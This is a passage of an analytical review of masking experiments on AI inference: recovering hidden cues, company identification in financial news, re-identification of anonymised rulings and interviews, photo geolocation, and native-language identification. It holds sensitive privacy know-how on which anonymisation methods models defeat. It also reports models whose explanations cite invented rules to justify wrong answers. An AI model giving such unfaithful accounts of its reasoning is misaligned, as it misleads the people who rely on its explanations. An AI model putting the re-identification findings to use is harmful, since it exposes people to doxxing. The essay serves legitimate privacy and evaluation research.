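| Hidden sign not recovered | 120 | 25% | 30 |
| All | 200 | 45% | 90 |

The overall figure of 45% describes neither group well. Two thirds of the correct answers come from the 80 photographs where the model could say what was on the sign.

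Reconstruction probably added less than 20 points to the model's accuracy. Crediting it with all 20 assumes that the model would also have scored 25% on the 80 photographs if it had been unable to recover the sign. It would probably have scored higher, because whatever gives away the sign, such as a famous building next to it, often gives away the city too. If it would have scored 60% on them, that is 48 correct answers, and reconstruction added only 12 more, or 6 points overall.

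Some recoveries are also lucky guesses. If the model either knows the cue or guesses at a fixed rate, then:

share known = (recovery rate − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate)

With a guessing rate of 10%, the model would have recovered (0.40 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or one third, of the signs. That is about 67 signs, and it would have guessed another 13 correctly.

The opposite error is to score a partial recovery as a failure. A model that can't reproduce "BERGA FASĀDES" may still work out that the covered words are Latvian, which is enough to name the country. The experimenter therefore has to decide beforehand how much of the cue the model must recover, and it makes sense to require the part the answer depends on.

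### Which came first

A model that can name the hidden cue may not have used it. In the Riga photograph, the stepped gable and the cobbles might lead the model to answer Riga. If it were then asked what was written on the covered sign, it could suggest Latvian words because it had already placed the street in Latvia. Recovery and accuracy would rise and fall together across the photographs, as in the table, even though the sign played no part in the answers. Asking about the sign first doesn't solve this, because the model can infer the city without writing it down.

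Sometimes a piece of context points to the answer only by helping the model reconstruct the cue. The odds in the football post are an example. If the experimenter changes "at 5,000 to 1" to "against all expectations", and the model can no longer name either the club or the city, the model probably inferred the city from the club. Such context is rare in photographs, because a building that helps to identify a sign is usually also direct evidence of the city.

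Another check is to tell the model what was hidden. If the model had already recovered and used the cue, telling it should have little effect on its inference. The same would happen if the cue was useless, so this check also needs a test of whether the model recovered the cue.

### News about unnamed companies

In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) ran a recovery test on company news. They were testing whether models can predict share prices from news about companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They hid the companies' identities because a model that recognised a company might recall what its shares did next. They used decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

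They replaced company names and ticker symbols with "the company", people's names with phrases such as "an executive", and dates with words such as "recently". They also removed share prices and every percentage price move. They kept earnings, revenue and the company's own forecasts, because these were the news. A separate program checked the masked text and found leftover names, tickers or dates in fewer than one case in 200.

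The recovery test gave each model 400 masked cases from the third quarter of 2025, with four candidate companies per case. The three wrong candidates came from the same sector and size group as the right one and had similar amounts of news coverage. In an earlier version with randomly drawn candidates, a guess based only on how much news each company had would have scored 36%, because the right company always had some. With matched candidates, the same guess scored 28%, which became the baseline.

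The commercial models picked the right company in 62% to 74% of cases, and Laya, a model with openly available weights, did so in 32%. With 400 cases, the margin of error on Laya's score is about 4.6 points either way, so Laya may only have been guessing at the baseline rate. If we correct for such guesses, the commercial models identified the company in roughly 47% to 64% of cases, and Laya in 6%.

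Picking from four candidates is easier than naming a company unprompted, so these rates may overstate how often the models would recover the name without a list. The test also doesn't show how the models identified the companies. As Dehkordi and colleagues point out, a drug approval or a store count can be enough to identify a company, and a model could match such details using domain knowledge. It could also have seen the news stories in training. All the models were released after the period the news covers, and the developers of the commercial ones don't disclose their training data.

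Dehkordi and colleagues caution that a model may recognise a retailer from its number of stores without remembering how its shares moved that week. They offer some indirect evidence that recognition wasn't driving the forecasts. They gave d1-ultra, the model that was best at recognising companies, the unmasked news for 5,923 cases. The correlation between its ranking of the shares and the actual ranking of the day's moves rose only from 0.026 to 0.029. But d1-ultra had already recognised most companies in the recovery test, so the names may have added little information.

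Laya provides a better comparison because it barely recognised the companies. Like the commercial models, it could rank the overnight price moves to some extent but not the moves after the market opened. Its overnight correlation was about half as strong as theirs (0.037 against 0.074 to 0.077), which could be due to a weaker model or less memorisation. Dehkordi and colleagues don't claim to have tested memorisation, but they plan to test it directly using news published after the models' release.

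### Names in court rulings and on Wikipedia

Researchers have run similar tests on people's names, and the results varied greatly depending on the text. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tested whether language models could identify people in anonymised rulings of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. The models identified only one person in 7,673 rulings, and the two that did so were small models trained on legal text.

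The researchers also hid the names on 10,000 Wikipedia pages about people and showed the models the first 1,000 characters of each. GPT-4 scored 0.71 on a generous measure that allowed five guesses and counted any matching part of a name, so "Max Orwell" would count as correct for George Orwell. It scored 0.65 on a stricter measure that gives most of the weight to surnames, which implies that it got the surname in about 62% of cases.

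Paraphrasing the pages lowered the average score of five open models only from 0.35 to 0.33, so the models can't have relied much on remembering the exact wording. They could still have learned the facts from those pages, since a paraphrase keeps the facts.

A Wikipedia biography opens with the facts that make a person notable, which models see many times in training, whereas a ruling concerns someone who may never have been in the news, and any press coverage may be scattered over many articles. The tests also used different models. Most of those used on the rulings were small, and GPT-4 saw only the 50 rulings for which other models had made the most reasonable guesses. It replied each time that the person wasn't in the text, which may have been a refusal. Only the court had the names, so there was also no way to know how many of the 7,673 people anyone could have identified.

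A small follow-up suggests that the models failed because they lacked information. The researchers took seven rulings in which they had identified the person by hand, and no model could identify anyone from the rulings alone. When the researchers supplied relevant news coverage, GPT-4 identified five of the seven people, though it gave a full name for only one. Seven hand-picked cases can't establish a rate, but they show that a model can fail a recovery test because it lacks a fact rather than because it can't combine facts. A failure therefore shows only that the model couldn't recover the cue with the information it had at the time. The study's conclusion that the risk was minimal for nearly all rulings is also limited to the models it tested, which had no web search and are now several generations old.

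### Redaction and rewriting

Models with web search can look up facts they never learned. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) gave three such models 53 interviews in which professionals had discussed their use of AI. The interviews came from a public collection of 1,250, and an earlier automated attack had traced each of the 53 to a specific person or small group, such as a paper's coauthors. The results therefore describe interviews known to be identifiable, about 4% of the collection.

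The researchers anonymised the interviews in several ways. Presidio, a Microsoft tool, finds and replaces explicit identifiers such as names, email addresses and dates. The researchers also had a language model rewrite the interviews, either once or repeatedly until a model could infer no more personal attributes. Their own system, AURA, looks for details that could identify the interviewee, then rewrites only the passages that contain them. DP-MLM replaces words at random according to a formal privacy rule, and its strictest setting changes the most.

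To measure how much information survived, they paired facts about each interviewee with facts about what that person had said. A language model then judged how many of the 4,758 pairs a reader could still recover.

| Method | Identified by GPT-5.1 | Identified by GPT-5.4-mini | Identified by Gemini 3 Flash | Content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 of 53 | 40 of 53 | 27 of 53 | 95.6% |
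| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, minimal instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA (one version) | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
| DP-MLM, strictest setting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

After the explicit identifiers were replaced, the models still identified between half and three quarters of the interviewees. This is clear enough as a privacy result, but it is harder to interpret as a recovery test because the models could find the names on the web. The result shows what the text and the web reveal together, but it provides little evidence about what the models had stored.

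Methods that gave stronger protection mostly kept less content, and the strictest version of DP-MLM left nothing useful. But AURA kept more content than repeated rewriting and still let the models identify fewer people. Much of its privacy advantage seems to come from looking for details peculiar to each interview. When AURA protected only the same eight standard attributes as repeated rewriting and used the same underlying model, the number of people identified was almost the same for both methods (10.7 for AURA and 11 for repeated rewriting, on average). AURA still kept 6.4 points more content, though the margin of error ran from 0.1 to 12.7.

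### Evidence lost along with the name

Cue masking involves the same trade-off. Suppose the experimenter in the invented example also paints over the surroundings of each sign. Recovery falls from 40% to 5%, and city accuracy falls from 45% to 30%. The extra 15-point fall could mean that the model had been reconstructing the signs, or that the surroundings were good evidence of the city by themselves. An ideal control would hide other context that is equally informative about the city but uninformative about the sign, but such context is hard to find.

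Names can also change what the rest of a text means. A struggling retailer that announces 10,000 redundancies may be close to failing, while the same announcement from a profitable technology company may be a sign of careful management. The two announcements become identical when the name and the number are hidden.

This example comes from *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which measured the information lost when financial text is anonymised. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the claim that anonymisation can "destroy more signal than it removes bias". The bias is look-ahead bias, where a model can seem to predict later events because it learned about them in training.

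Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini transcripts of calls in which companies discuss their results with investors, and had it score the chance that S&P, a credit rating agency, would downgrade each company within a year. The 2,488 transcripts in the main set date from after October 2023, when the model's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have learned the outcomes in training.

They anonymised the transcripts in two ways. The first replaced names, places, dates and numbers with placeholders. The second had GPT-4o-mini mask the text and, for up to three rounds, rewrite it if a model could still identify the company or the date. They then ran a recovery test on both versions and compared the model's scores with actual downgrades. The last column shows how much the chance of a downgrade rose when the model's score was one standard deviation higher, so a larger number means a more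 informative score.

| Transcript | Company names recovered | Rise in downgrade risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 6.1 points |
| Placeholders | 66.88% | 4.7 points |
| Masked and rewritten | 9.04% | 4.9 points |

Anonymisation reduced the signal by about a fifth. When Wu and colleagues used the original and anonymised scores together, the anonymised score added no detectable signal to the original.

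GPT-4o-mini could name two thirds of the companies behind the placeholders and fewer than a tenth of those in the rewritten transcripts, yet its scores were about equally informative for both versions. If it had been recovering the names and using them, the placeholder version should have kept more of the signal. This is a good reason not to equate recovering a cue with using it, but it isn't proof. The placeholders covered more of the text (about 19%, compared with 12% by a roughly similar measure), and the extra losses may have cancelled out any benefit from the recovered names.

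Wu and colleagues restored one category of detail at a time in the placeholder version to see which ones mattered. Restoring the numbers and dates, or the names of companies and people, recovered much more of the original score than restoring places did, but no single category recovered all of it.

They also had the model assess ten credit-risk factors in each transcript and quote a passage to support each assessment. Anonymisation sometimes removed the supporting passage or led the model to cite another one. In other cases, the model cited the same passage but assessed the risk differently. They used Shapley shares to attribute about 41% of the lost signal to changes in which evidence the model cited and 59% to changes in how it interpreted the same evidence. An experimenter who counted only the words that the mask removed would miss this larger share.

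Wu and colleagues showed that anonymisation removed legitimate evidence, but not that it removed more evidence than bias. They looked for look-ahead bias by adding transcripts from the year before the training cutoff. If the model remembered what happened to those companies, its scores should have been more informative in that year. For the original transcripts they were 0.5 points less informative, which gave no sign of bias. But the reported statistics imply a 95% interval from about −3.7 to +2.7 points for this difference, and anonymisation made the scores only 1.2 to 1.4 points less informative. The data are therefore also compatible with a bias as large as the lost signal.

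Its measure of the damage to each document could be useful in other masking experiments because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. Let *R* be the model's score on the original document and *A* its score on the anonymised one, both standardised, and let ρ be the correlation between the two across all documents:

gap = | A ÷ ρ − R |

The correlation was about 0.90 for both methods. A document with an original score of 1.0 and an anonymised score of 0.5 would have a gap of |0.5 − 1.0|, or 0.5. Anonymised scores predicted downgrades less well where the gap was larger. An experimenter could use the gap to find the documents whose scores the mask had changed most and read those first.

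## What masking shows about location inference from photographs

Text is an obvious cue to mask in a photograph because a street name can identify a city by itself and is easy to cover. Experiments that mask text have produced very different results. Masking it seems to cut leading models' accuracy by about half on street scenes from around the world, but it changed fewer than one in fifty of a smaller model's answers on photographs from Los Angeles.

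### Street scenes from around the world

Li and colleagues, whose benchmark includes the Riga photograph, tested the effect of text on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. They used one set of 6,152 street scenes from 396 cities in 123 countries, and another of 2,929 photographs that users had uploaded to Google Maps, showing restaurants, hotels, parks and similar places in the United States.

| Photographs | Model | City accuracy with text | City accuracy without text | Retention | Median error with text | Median error without text |
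|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global streets | o3 | 46.6% | 24.0% | 0.52 | 3.7 km | 186.9 km |
| Global streets | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8% | 21.0% | 0.43 | 2.6 km | 110.6 km |
| US places | o3 | 26.1% | 18.9% | 0.72 | 192.3 km | 248.7 km |
| US places | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.9% | 21.4% | 0.77 | 146.3 km | 167.1 km |

Without text, the models kept about half their city accuracy on the street scenes and about three quarters on the American places. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the many chain names and generic business labels in the American photographs.

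Without text, half of o3's answers for the street scenes were still within 187 km of the true location, and half of Gemini's were within 111 km. The models often could no longer identify the city but still chose the right region. In one photograph from the set, of a wooded footpath in Echternach, Luxembourg, o3 reported no readable text. It cited a green handrail, the ivy and a pastel stucco house, and answered Cochem, a German town about 69 km away. Li and colleagues don't report country-level accuracy for the text test, so it's unclear how often the models got the country wrong as well as the city.

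The way the researchers chose the street scenes may have made text more useful than in ordinary snapshots. They started with 8,568 photographs and kept the 6,178 that were of good quality and free of glare and reflections, so the signs are probably easier to read than usual. They then removed by hand the photographs without signs or other clear clues, but there were only 26 of these, so this step probably didn't add much bias.

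### Masked copies or different photographs?

Li and colleagues call this a text-masking test, but they don't name the text detector or say what they replaced the text with, and they report no control mask. They write that they compared performance on images "with and without these cues". This could mean original photographs and masked copies, or photographs that contain text and others that don't.

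The "with text" score probably covers only the photographs that contain text. In the main experiment, o3 named the right city for 42.0% of the street scenes. If the text test had used the whole set, o3's accuracy with text should have been about the same, but it was 46.6%. Chance is unlikely to produce such a gap with over 6,000 photographs.

If the "without text" score covers the remaining photographs, the two scores should average out to the main result. With *t* as the share of photographs that contain text:

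overall accuracy = t × accuracy with text + (1 − t) × accuracy without text

If *t* is the share of photographs with text, o3's scores give 42.0 = *t* × 46.6 + (1 − *t*) × 24.0, so *t* is about 0.80. Gemini's scores on the same photographs give 0.83. On the American places, the shares are 0.69 for o3 and 0.77 for Gemini. All four shares are believable. The two American figures differ by more than rounding allows, which is odd if Li and colleagues sorted the photographs once for both models, but they may have relied on each model's own report of the text it saw. These shares don't prove that they compared different photographs, because masked copies could produce the same scores.

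Photographs without text are often hard to locate for other reasons, so it matters whether Li and colleagues compared different photographs. A country road, for example, has no shop signs, but it also has few distinctive buildings. *AI Knows Where You Are* found that ten models placed 37.4% of urban scenes in South Korea within 20 km of the correct location, but only 13.6% of rural ones. If Li and colleagues did compare different photographs, part of the fall they measured may come from such differences. The retention figures of 0.52 and 0.43 are therefore weaker evidence of reliance on text than they first appear.

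### Shopping districts in South Korea

The Korean study also includes an experiment that definitely compared the same photographs before and after editing. Its benchmark, KoreaGEO, has 1,080 Street View images, with 30 for each of nine types of place in each of four city groups. The researchers covered the key text by hand in the 120 images of shopping and leisure districts, as an ordinary person might before posting a picture. The table gives the share of images that each model placed within a certain distance of their true location, before and after the edit.

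| Model | Within 1 km | Within 20 km | Within 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.7% → 15.8% | 42.5% → 40.8% | 67.5% → 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.3% → 17.5% | 49.2% → 44.2% | 77.5% → 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% → 9.2% | 43.3% → 35.8% | 67.5% → 60.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.3% → 10.8% | 37.5% → 32.5% | 68.3% → 54.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.3% → 3.3% | 38.3% → 23.3% | 70.8% → 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.3% → 4.2% | 40.0% → 30.8% | 68.3% → 45.8% |
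| GPT-4.1 nano | 4.2% → 2.5% | 35.0% → 21.7% | 69.2% → 42.5% |

o3 hardly needed the text. It lost one image at 1 km and two at each of the wider distances. GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model, lost 32 images at 100 km.

The seven models lost an average of 14 percentage points of accuracy at 100 km and less than 3 at 1 km, where they had little accuracy to lose. The researchers describe the losses as greatest when the answer had to be precise, which is the opposite of the pattern in percentage points. As a share of original accuracy, the models lost between a fifth and a quarter at all three distances in the table. The proportional loss was much steeper only at 100 metres, where the seven models had just nine correct answers between them before the edit and three after it.

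After the edit, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini also did suspiciously badly at 100 km, slightly worse than a model that always answered Seoul. Such a model would place about half of the 120 images within 100 km, because half come from Seoul or a group of mostly satellite cities close to it.

A model that loses a useful cue would normally fall back on its default answer, and GPT-4.1 nano's default seems to be Seoul. In the full benchmark, it placed 96.7% of 270 Seoul scenes within 20 km, and the researchers attribute such high scores to small models naming Seoul too often. At that rate, it should have placed about 29 of the 30 Seoul images in this experiment within 20 km. After the edits, it placed only 26 of all 120 images that close. The edits seem to have moved the model off its default or stopped it from giving a usable answer. The researchers report no control edits and don't say how many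 replies were refusals, so part of the small models' loss may be a masking artifact.

They conclude that people can protect themselves effectively by covering text, but their results for the best models are less reassuring. Gemini placed 28 images within 1 km before the edit and 21 after it. Anyone seriously trying to find a person would use a model like Gemini.

Covering other kinds of text might have had a larger effect. Across the whole benchmark, models placed 40.4% of images within 20 km when the text was about transport, such as a station name, compared with 35.6% for commercial signs and 29.1% for images labelled as having no type of text. These figures come from different images, so they have the same weakness as a comparison of urban and rural scenes. But it makes sense that a station name would help more than a shop sign.

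### Clues covered in single photographs

The experiments on individual photographs in *Doxing via the Lens* are best treated as anecdotes. When the researchers covered only a stainless-steel cross in the photograph of the church in Suzhou, o3 could no longer identify the exact location but still identified the city. In a photograph taken in Cleveland, Ohio, they covered the main clue and o3 still found the right spot, citing the waterfront and the railway tracks.

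Redundancy can easily explain the difference between the two cases in hindsight, but the researchers chose both the photographs and the clues to cover. They report seeing the first outcome several times in similar experiments but give no count. They also used o3 through ChatGPT, which can zoom in on a picture and search the web, so the Cleveland answer may have relied partly on a search based on the remaining clues.

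In a slightly larger experiment, researchers blurred the revealing clues by hand and counted how many answers fell within 564 metres of the true location, the radius that California's privacy law uses to define precise geolocation.

| Model | Within 564 m | Median error | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.4% → 6.7% | 0.24 km → 5.72 km | 94.7% → 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% → 0% | 1.34 km → 3.74 km | 100% → 70.0% |
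| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% → 25.0% | 1.03 km → 1.62 km | 100% → 100% |

After blurring, the models often missed the exact address but still guessed a location near it. Even o3's median error stayed below 6 km, which would usually put the guess in the right city or a neighbouring one. But the median covers only usable answers, and both OpenAI models gave fewer of those after the blur. If they declined to answer for the hardest photographs, their median errors understate the blur's effect.

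The researchers don't state how many photographs they used. The percentages fit a set of about 20, in which case Gemini's fall from 50% to 25% is a difference of five photographs. They also seem to have picked easy photographs. On their full benchmark of 500, mostly from California, o3 came within 564 metres only 14.7% of the time.

In another of the researchers' photographs, street signs read "Edgewood" and "Norwood". When they added moderate random noise, o3 misread the signs as "Englewood" and "Dogwood" and placed the scene wrongly. When they added more noise, its answer partly recovered. They think o3 stopped relying on the text and used the remaining clues instead. One photograph can't confirm this, but the result is a good reason to check that blurred text is completely illegible. Otherwise the model may misread a sign and choose the wrong place, and the experimenter would attribute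 the error to losing the sign rather than to misreading it.

### Eight districts of Los Angeles

Lee and colleagues gave the model a much narrower problem, choosing among eight parts of Greater Los Angeles. CLIP got 39.0% of the test images right without extra training. Training only the final step that turns its image features into an answer made little difference. Changing the part of the model that processes the image raised accuracy to between 75.9% and 82.1%.

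The table shows exactly how often removing each cue changed the answers of a model version trained with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable components to a network and leaves its original weights unchanged. This version got 78.4% of the 1,363 original test images right.

| Cue removed | Answers changed | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetation | 7.92% | 108 |
| Sky | 5.65% | 77 |
| Vehicles | 1.91% | 26 |
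| Text | 1.83% | 25 |

Accuracy can't fall by more than the share of answers that change, so removing text cost the model at most 1.83 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues used random control masks that match each cue's area but not its content, and they show the results for these masks only in a chart. A random mask the size of the sky may remove buildings and trees, and so do more damage than masking the sky itself. Lee and colleagues warn that the results can't rank the cues by causal importance. They also trained each version only once and report no margins of error.

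The order of the cues may also reflect the model's memory of specific training scenes, since 80% of the test images were taken within 50 metres of a training image. Removing vegetation might then hide particular trees the model had learned, rather than a kind of planting typical of a district. Only 277 test images were taken farther away, and a separate result for those would have helped distinguish these explanations.

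### Outlines, blur and shuffled squares

Lee and colleagues also altered whole pictures to test whether training had taught CLIP to recognise the general structure of a scene. They reduced some pictures to their edges and heavily blurred others. Full fine-tuning, which updates the model's entire image-processing part, improved accuracy on both, but the model retained a smaller share of its original accuracy.

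The last column below corrects retention for guessing. It uses a baseline of 12.5%, the score from guessing evenly among eight districts.

| Pictures | Version of CLIP | Accuracy | Retention | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | No extra training | 21.5% | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Edges | Full fine-tuning | 38.3% | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Blurred | No extra training | 22.1% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Blurred | Full fine-tuning | 45.2% | 0.55 | 0.47 |

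After correcting for guessing, full fine-tuning raises retention instead of lowering it. Untrained CLIP's 21.5% on the edge pictures is only nine points better than guessing, so most of the correct answers behind its retention of 0.55 could have been lucky guesses. The true baseline can't be below 12.5%, because the most common of eight districts must account for at least an eighth of the images, and a higher baseline would increase the trained model's lead. Even so, Lee and colleagues are right not to claim that a scene's general structure is enough for the task, because the fine-tuned model got 82.1% of the original pictures right, far more than it did with edges alone.

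In another test, they cut the pictures into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffled them. This changed between 43% and 46% of answers for the model versions with a retrained image-processing part, but only between 11% and 15% for the others. They interpret the difference as a sign that the versions with the retrained part are more sensitive to the layout of the scene.

A control experiment used 2,000 shuffled pictures from Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects unrelated to location. Untrained CLIP's accuracy fell from 89.65% to 33.90%. Shuffling therefore disrupts recognition in general, so a changed answer about a district doesn't show that the model had been using anything specific to places.

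Shuffling ruined the untrained model's recognition of objects but changed only 12.4% of its answers about location. Untrained CLIP may have named the same few districts for most pictures, in which case its answers would rarely change however badly the picture was damaged. Part of the apparent increase in sensitivity to layout would then come from the trained versions' answers depending on the picture at all. Counting how often each version named each district would help to settle this.

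### Why the results for text differ

The three experiments on text differ in several ways at once.

| | Global streets | Korean shopping districts | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which city in the world? | Where in South Korea? | Which of eight districts? |
| Model | o3 | o3 | CLIP trained with LoRA |
| Text hidden | Signs, shop names and licence plates | Key text only | Text found by a detector |
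| Result | City accuracy 46.6% → 24.0% | Within 20 km 42.5% → 40.8% | 1.83% of answers changed |

The scale of the task probably explains much of the difference. In the global street photographs, even a common word can narrow the search to one country if the model recognises the language. In the Korean experiment, the prompt stated that the photographs came from South Korea, so Korean lettering added no information about the country. The Los Angeles districts are all in the same metropolitan area. Korean shop signs might still identify Koreatown, but averaging over eight districts would hide most of that effect.

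o3 lost about half its accuracy on the global streets and almost none in South Korea, so the type of model can't explain the difference. Gemini's results follow the same pattern, with a retention of 0.43 on the global streets and 0.90 within 20 km in South Korea. But the masks differed too. The Korean researchers covered only the key text, so some useful words may have stayed visible, and Li and colleagues may not have masked anything. A direct test would be to cover the text in the global street scenes and ask about each scene with and without naming the country in the prompt. A much smaller loss when the country is named would mean that the models had been using text largely to find the country.

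The choice of model does matter for the Los Angeles result. CLIP shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so a shop sign that spans a twentieth of the picture's width ends up about 11 pixels wide. Nobody could read a street name at that size. The lettering may be lost before the experimenter masks it, in which case the result is weak evidence of how useful the signs would be to a model that could read them. Vegetation and sky survive the shrinking much better, because they fill large areas and a model can use their colour and rough shape.

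The averages also depend on the share of images that contain text. That share is 77% in KoreaGEO, and the shares calculated from Li and colleagues' scores are similar. Lee and colleagues don't report it for Los Angeles. If only a quarter of their test images contained text, the overall switch rate of 1.83% would mean a rate of 7.3% among those images, which is close to the overall figure for vegetation but still far from the loss on the global streets.

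All the models in these text experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, could still locate some of the photographs that Wu and colleagues' privacy system had edited, but those edits went well beyond hiding text. The older results show no clear trend to extrapolate from. In South Korea, the strongest models lost the least when the text was covered. On the global streets, Gemini was more accurate than o3 when text was visible but less accurate without it.

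## What masking shows about inferring a writer's origin and identity from text

Unlike a photograph, a post or an essay gives a model only writing to go on, and several kinds of evidence overlap in the same few words. For example, an invented post by someone from Philadelphia might mention SEPTA, which runs the city's public transport, or the Phillies, its baseball team. It might also use "jawn", a local word that can stand for almost any thing, or "done work", where most English speakers would say "done with work". People in Canada also use that construction.

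| Hidden so far | What remains |
|---|---|
| Nothing | I was born in Philadelphia. When I'm done work, I take SEPTA to the Phillies game and buy that pretzel jawn by the gate. |
| Stated fact | When I'm done work, I take SEPTA to the Phillies game and buy that pretzel jawn by the gate. |
| Names | When I'm done work, I take the train to the baseball game and buy that pretzel jawn by the gate. |
| Topic | When I'm done work, I go out and buy that jawn. |
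| Dialect word | When I'm done work, I go out and buy that thing. |
| Grammar | When I'm done with work, I go out and buy that thing. |

The text points to Philadelphia until the dialect word "jawn" is removed. The remaining grammar would fit Toronto as well, and the last version could come from anywhere. Spelling belongs with grammar at the bottom of the list of cues, because writers rarely notice what their spelling reveals and an experimenter can hardly remove it without rewriting the whole text.

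### Place names and dialect words

Software that locates writers has long mixed these layers. Rahimi, Cohn and Baldwin (2017), in *A Neural Model for User Geolocation and Lexical Dialectology*, trained a small neural network to locate Twitter users from the words in their tweets, then listed the words it treated as most similar to each city's name. For Philadelphia, the list included "septa", "phillies" and "flyers" (the ice hockey team), along with "jawn" and "erked", a spelling of "irked". A dialect researcher wants only the last two, but any word that occurs mostly in one place helps to locate a writer. Rahimi and colleagues didn't hide either kind of word, so their lists can't show how well the network would have done with only one kind.

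Forensic linguists care about the difference because the author of a ransom note can easily mention a false city but may not notice using a regional word. Roemling, Scherrer and Miletić (2024), in *Explainability of machine learning approaches in forensic linguistics*, examined it by masking single words. They trained a classifier to tell where posts came from on Jodel, an anonymous app popular with students in the German-speaking countries. The classifier was right 74.9% of the time when choosing between Germany, Austria and Switzerland, compared with 33% for guessing. With Germany split into three regions, making five choices, it was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

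To find the words behind the correct answers, they removed one word at a time and recorded how far the classifier's score for the right region fell:

impact of a word = score with the word − score without it

If a post scores 0.90 for Austria and 0.60 without the word "Matura" (the Austrian school-leaving exam), the word's impact is 0.30. Roemling and colleagues kept the five words with the highest impact in each post. They discarded any word that appeared for more than one region or in only one post, averaged the impact of each remaining word, and listed the top 100 for each region.

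On average, 14% of the listed words were place names or similar, such as "Zürich" and "Österreicher" (an Austrian). Many others were regional words and spellings. The Swiss list had "isch" for "ist" (is), and the list for northern Germany had several forms of "gucken" (to look). The classifier also identified some Swiss posts because they were in French, with words like "pourquoi" high on the list, so part of its success at telling the countries apart had nothing to do with varieties of German.

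The 14% does not measure how much of the classifier's accuracy comes from place names. The list ignores how often a word occurs, so a village name that appears in two posts counts as much as a Swiss spelling of "is" that may appear in hundreds. The method also misses redundancy, for example when a post mentions both Zürich and Bern. And the filter can discard a well-known city because it was among the top five words in a single post from another region, which can easily happen when the average post is only about 12 words long. These faults skew the figure in different directions, so the true contribution could be larger or smaller. Roemling and colleagues suggest removing names before training the classifier, which would put more weight on dialect. Comparing accuracy with and without the names would measure their contribution more directly.

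### The native language behind an English essay

People who write in a second language carry over habits from their first. An Italian may write "sensible" to mean "sensitive", because the Italian word is "sensibile". *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* (Uluslu, Kew and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models infer a writer's native language from such habits or from more obvious clues. It used 440 English essays by native speakers of French, German, Italian and Spanish. Each essay answered one of eight set questions, and speakers of all four languages answered every question, so topic alone should reveal little.

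The basic prompt told the model to judge only the language and to ignore names, places and cultural references. For a second test, the researchers used a named-entity recogniser to replace the name of every person, place and organisation in the essays with a redaction mark. They report macro-F1, the measure from the résumé experiment. Guessing among four languages would score about 25. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 96.5 on the full essays and 96.4 on the redacted ones. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 93.9 to 92.7, and a small Llama model fell from 72.7 to 71.1.

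So the models made little use of the names in the essays, or at least could do without them. Yet Uluslu and colleagues conclude that the high scores come from superficial clues and not from linguistic analysis, mainly because of a different experiment in which they added clues to the essays. Some essays got a signature with a name and address typical of one country. Others got a stereotyped remark, such as a fun fact about drinking espresso standing at the bar. The clue either matched or contradicted the writer's native language, and the prompt included an instruction to ignore the clue.

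| Added to the essay | Full text | Names redacted | Error reports only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.5 | 96.4 | 73.7 |
| True signature | 100.0 | 96.0 | 74.6 |
| False signature | 24.6 | 95.6 | 73.2 |
| True stereotype | 99.8 | 99.9 | 74.0 |
| False stereotype | 31.0 | 28.3 | 73.1 |

These scores are for Llama 3.3 70B. A false signature lowered its score from nearly perfect to no better than guessing, despite the instruction. Uluslu and colleagues found that the models' explanations never mentioned the signature and sometimes cited invented linguistic rules to justify the wrong answer, so the explanations didn't help diagnose the problem. Redaction solved the problem with the false signature, which consists of names and addresses, but didn't help with the espresso reference, which contains no name to redact.

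Removing a cue tests something different from contradicting it. The false signatures show that a name can outweigh everything else in an essay. They don't show that the model was using names in the original essays, and the redaction test suggests that it hardly needed them. Clues that redaction leaves behind could still support the authors' conclusion. For example, a German who writes about "making my Abitur", the German school-leaving exam, reveals as much as a signature would.

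The last column of the table comes from an attempt to remove those clues too. Three copies of the model read the essay without being told what their reports were for. One reported odd grammar, one reported odd word choice, and one reported idioms translated literally. A fourth copy then named the native language from the reports alone. It scored 73.7, and the added clues barely changed that.

With linguistic evidence, the model can therefore do far better than guessing. But the 23-point drop from 96.5 to 73.7 has two possible causes. The model can't see the cultural references, and the reports may leave out linguistic evidence that it would have used in the full text. The second cause must account for some of the drop, since, as Uluslu and colleagues acknowledge, a writer who makes few mistakes leaves little to report. The three kinds of report also overlap a good deal. Idioms alone gave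 70.9, nearly as high as all three together, so leaving out either of the other two would probably have made little difference. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to delete the cultural references from the essays themselves and leave the mistakes in place.

### What anonymised posts still reveal

Commercial anonymisers mostly mask stated facts and names. When Yukhymenko and colleagues ran their invented comments through Azure's tool, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 80.0% to around 50%. It kept a little under two thirds of its original accuracy, as it did on the real Reddit comments that Staab and colleagues anonymised. For most other attributes, it kept a larger share.

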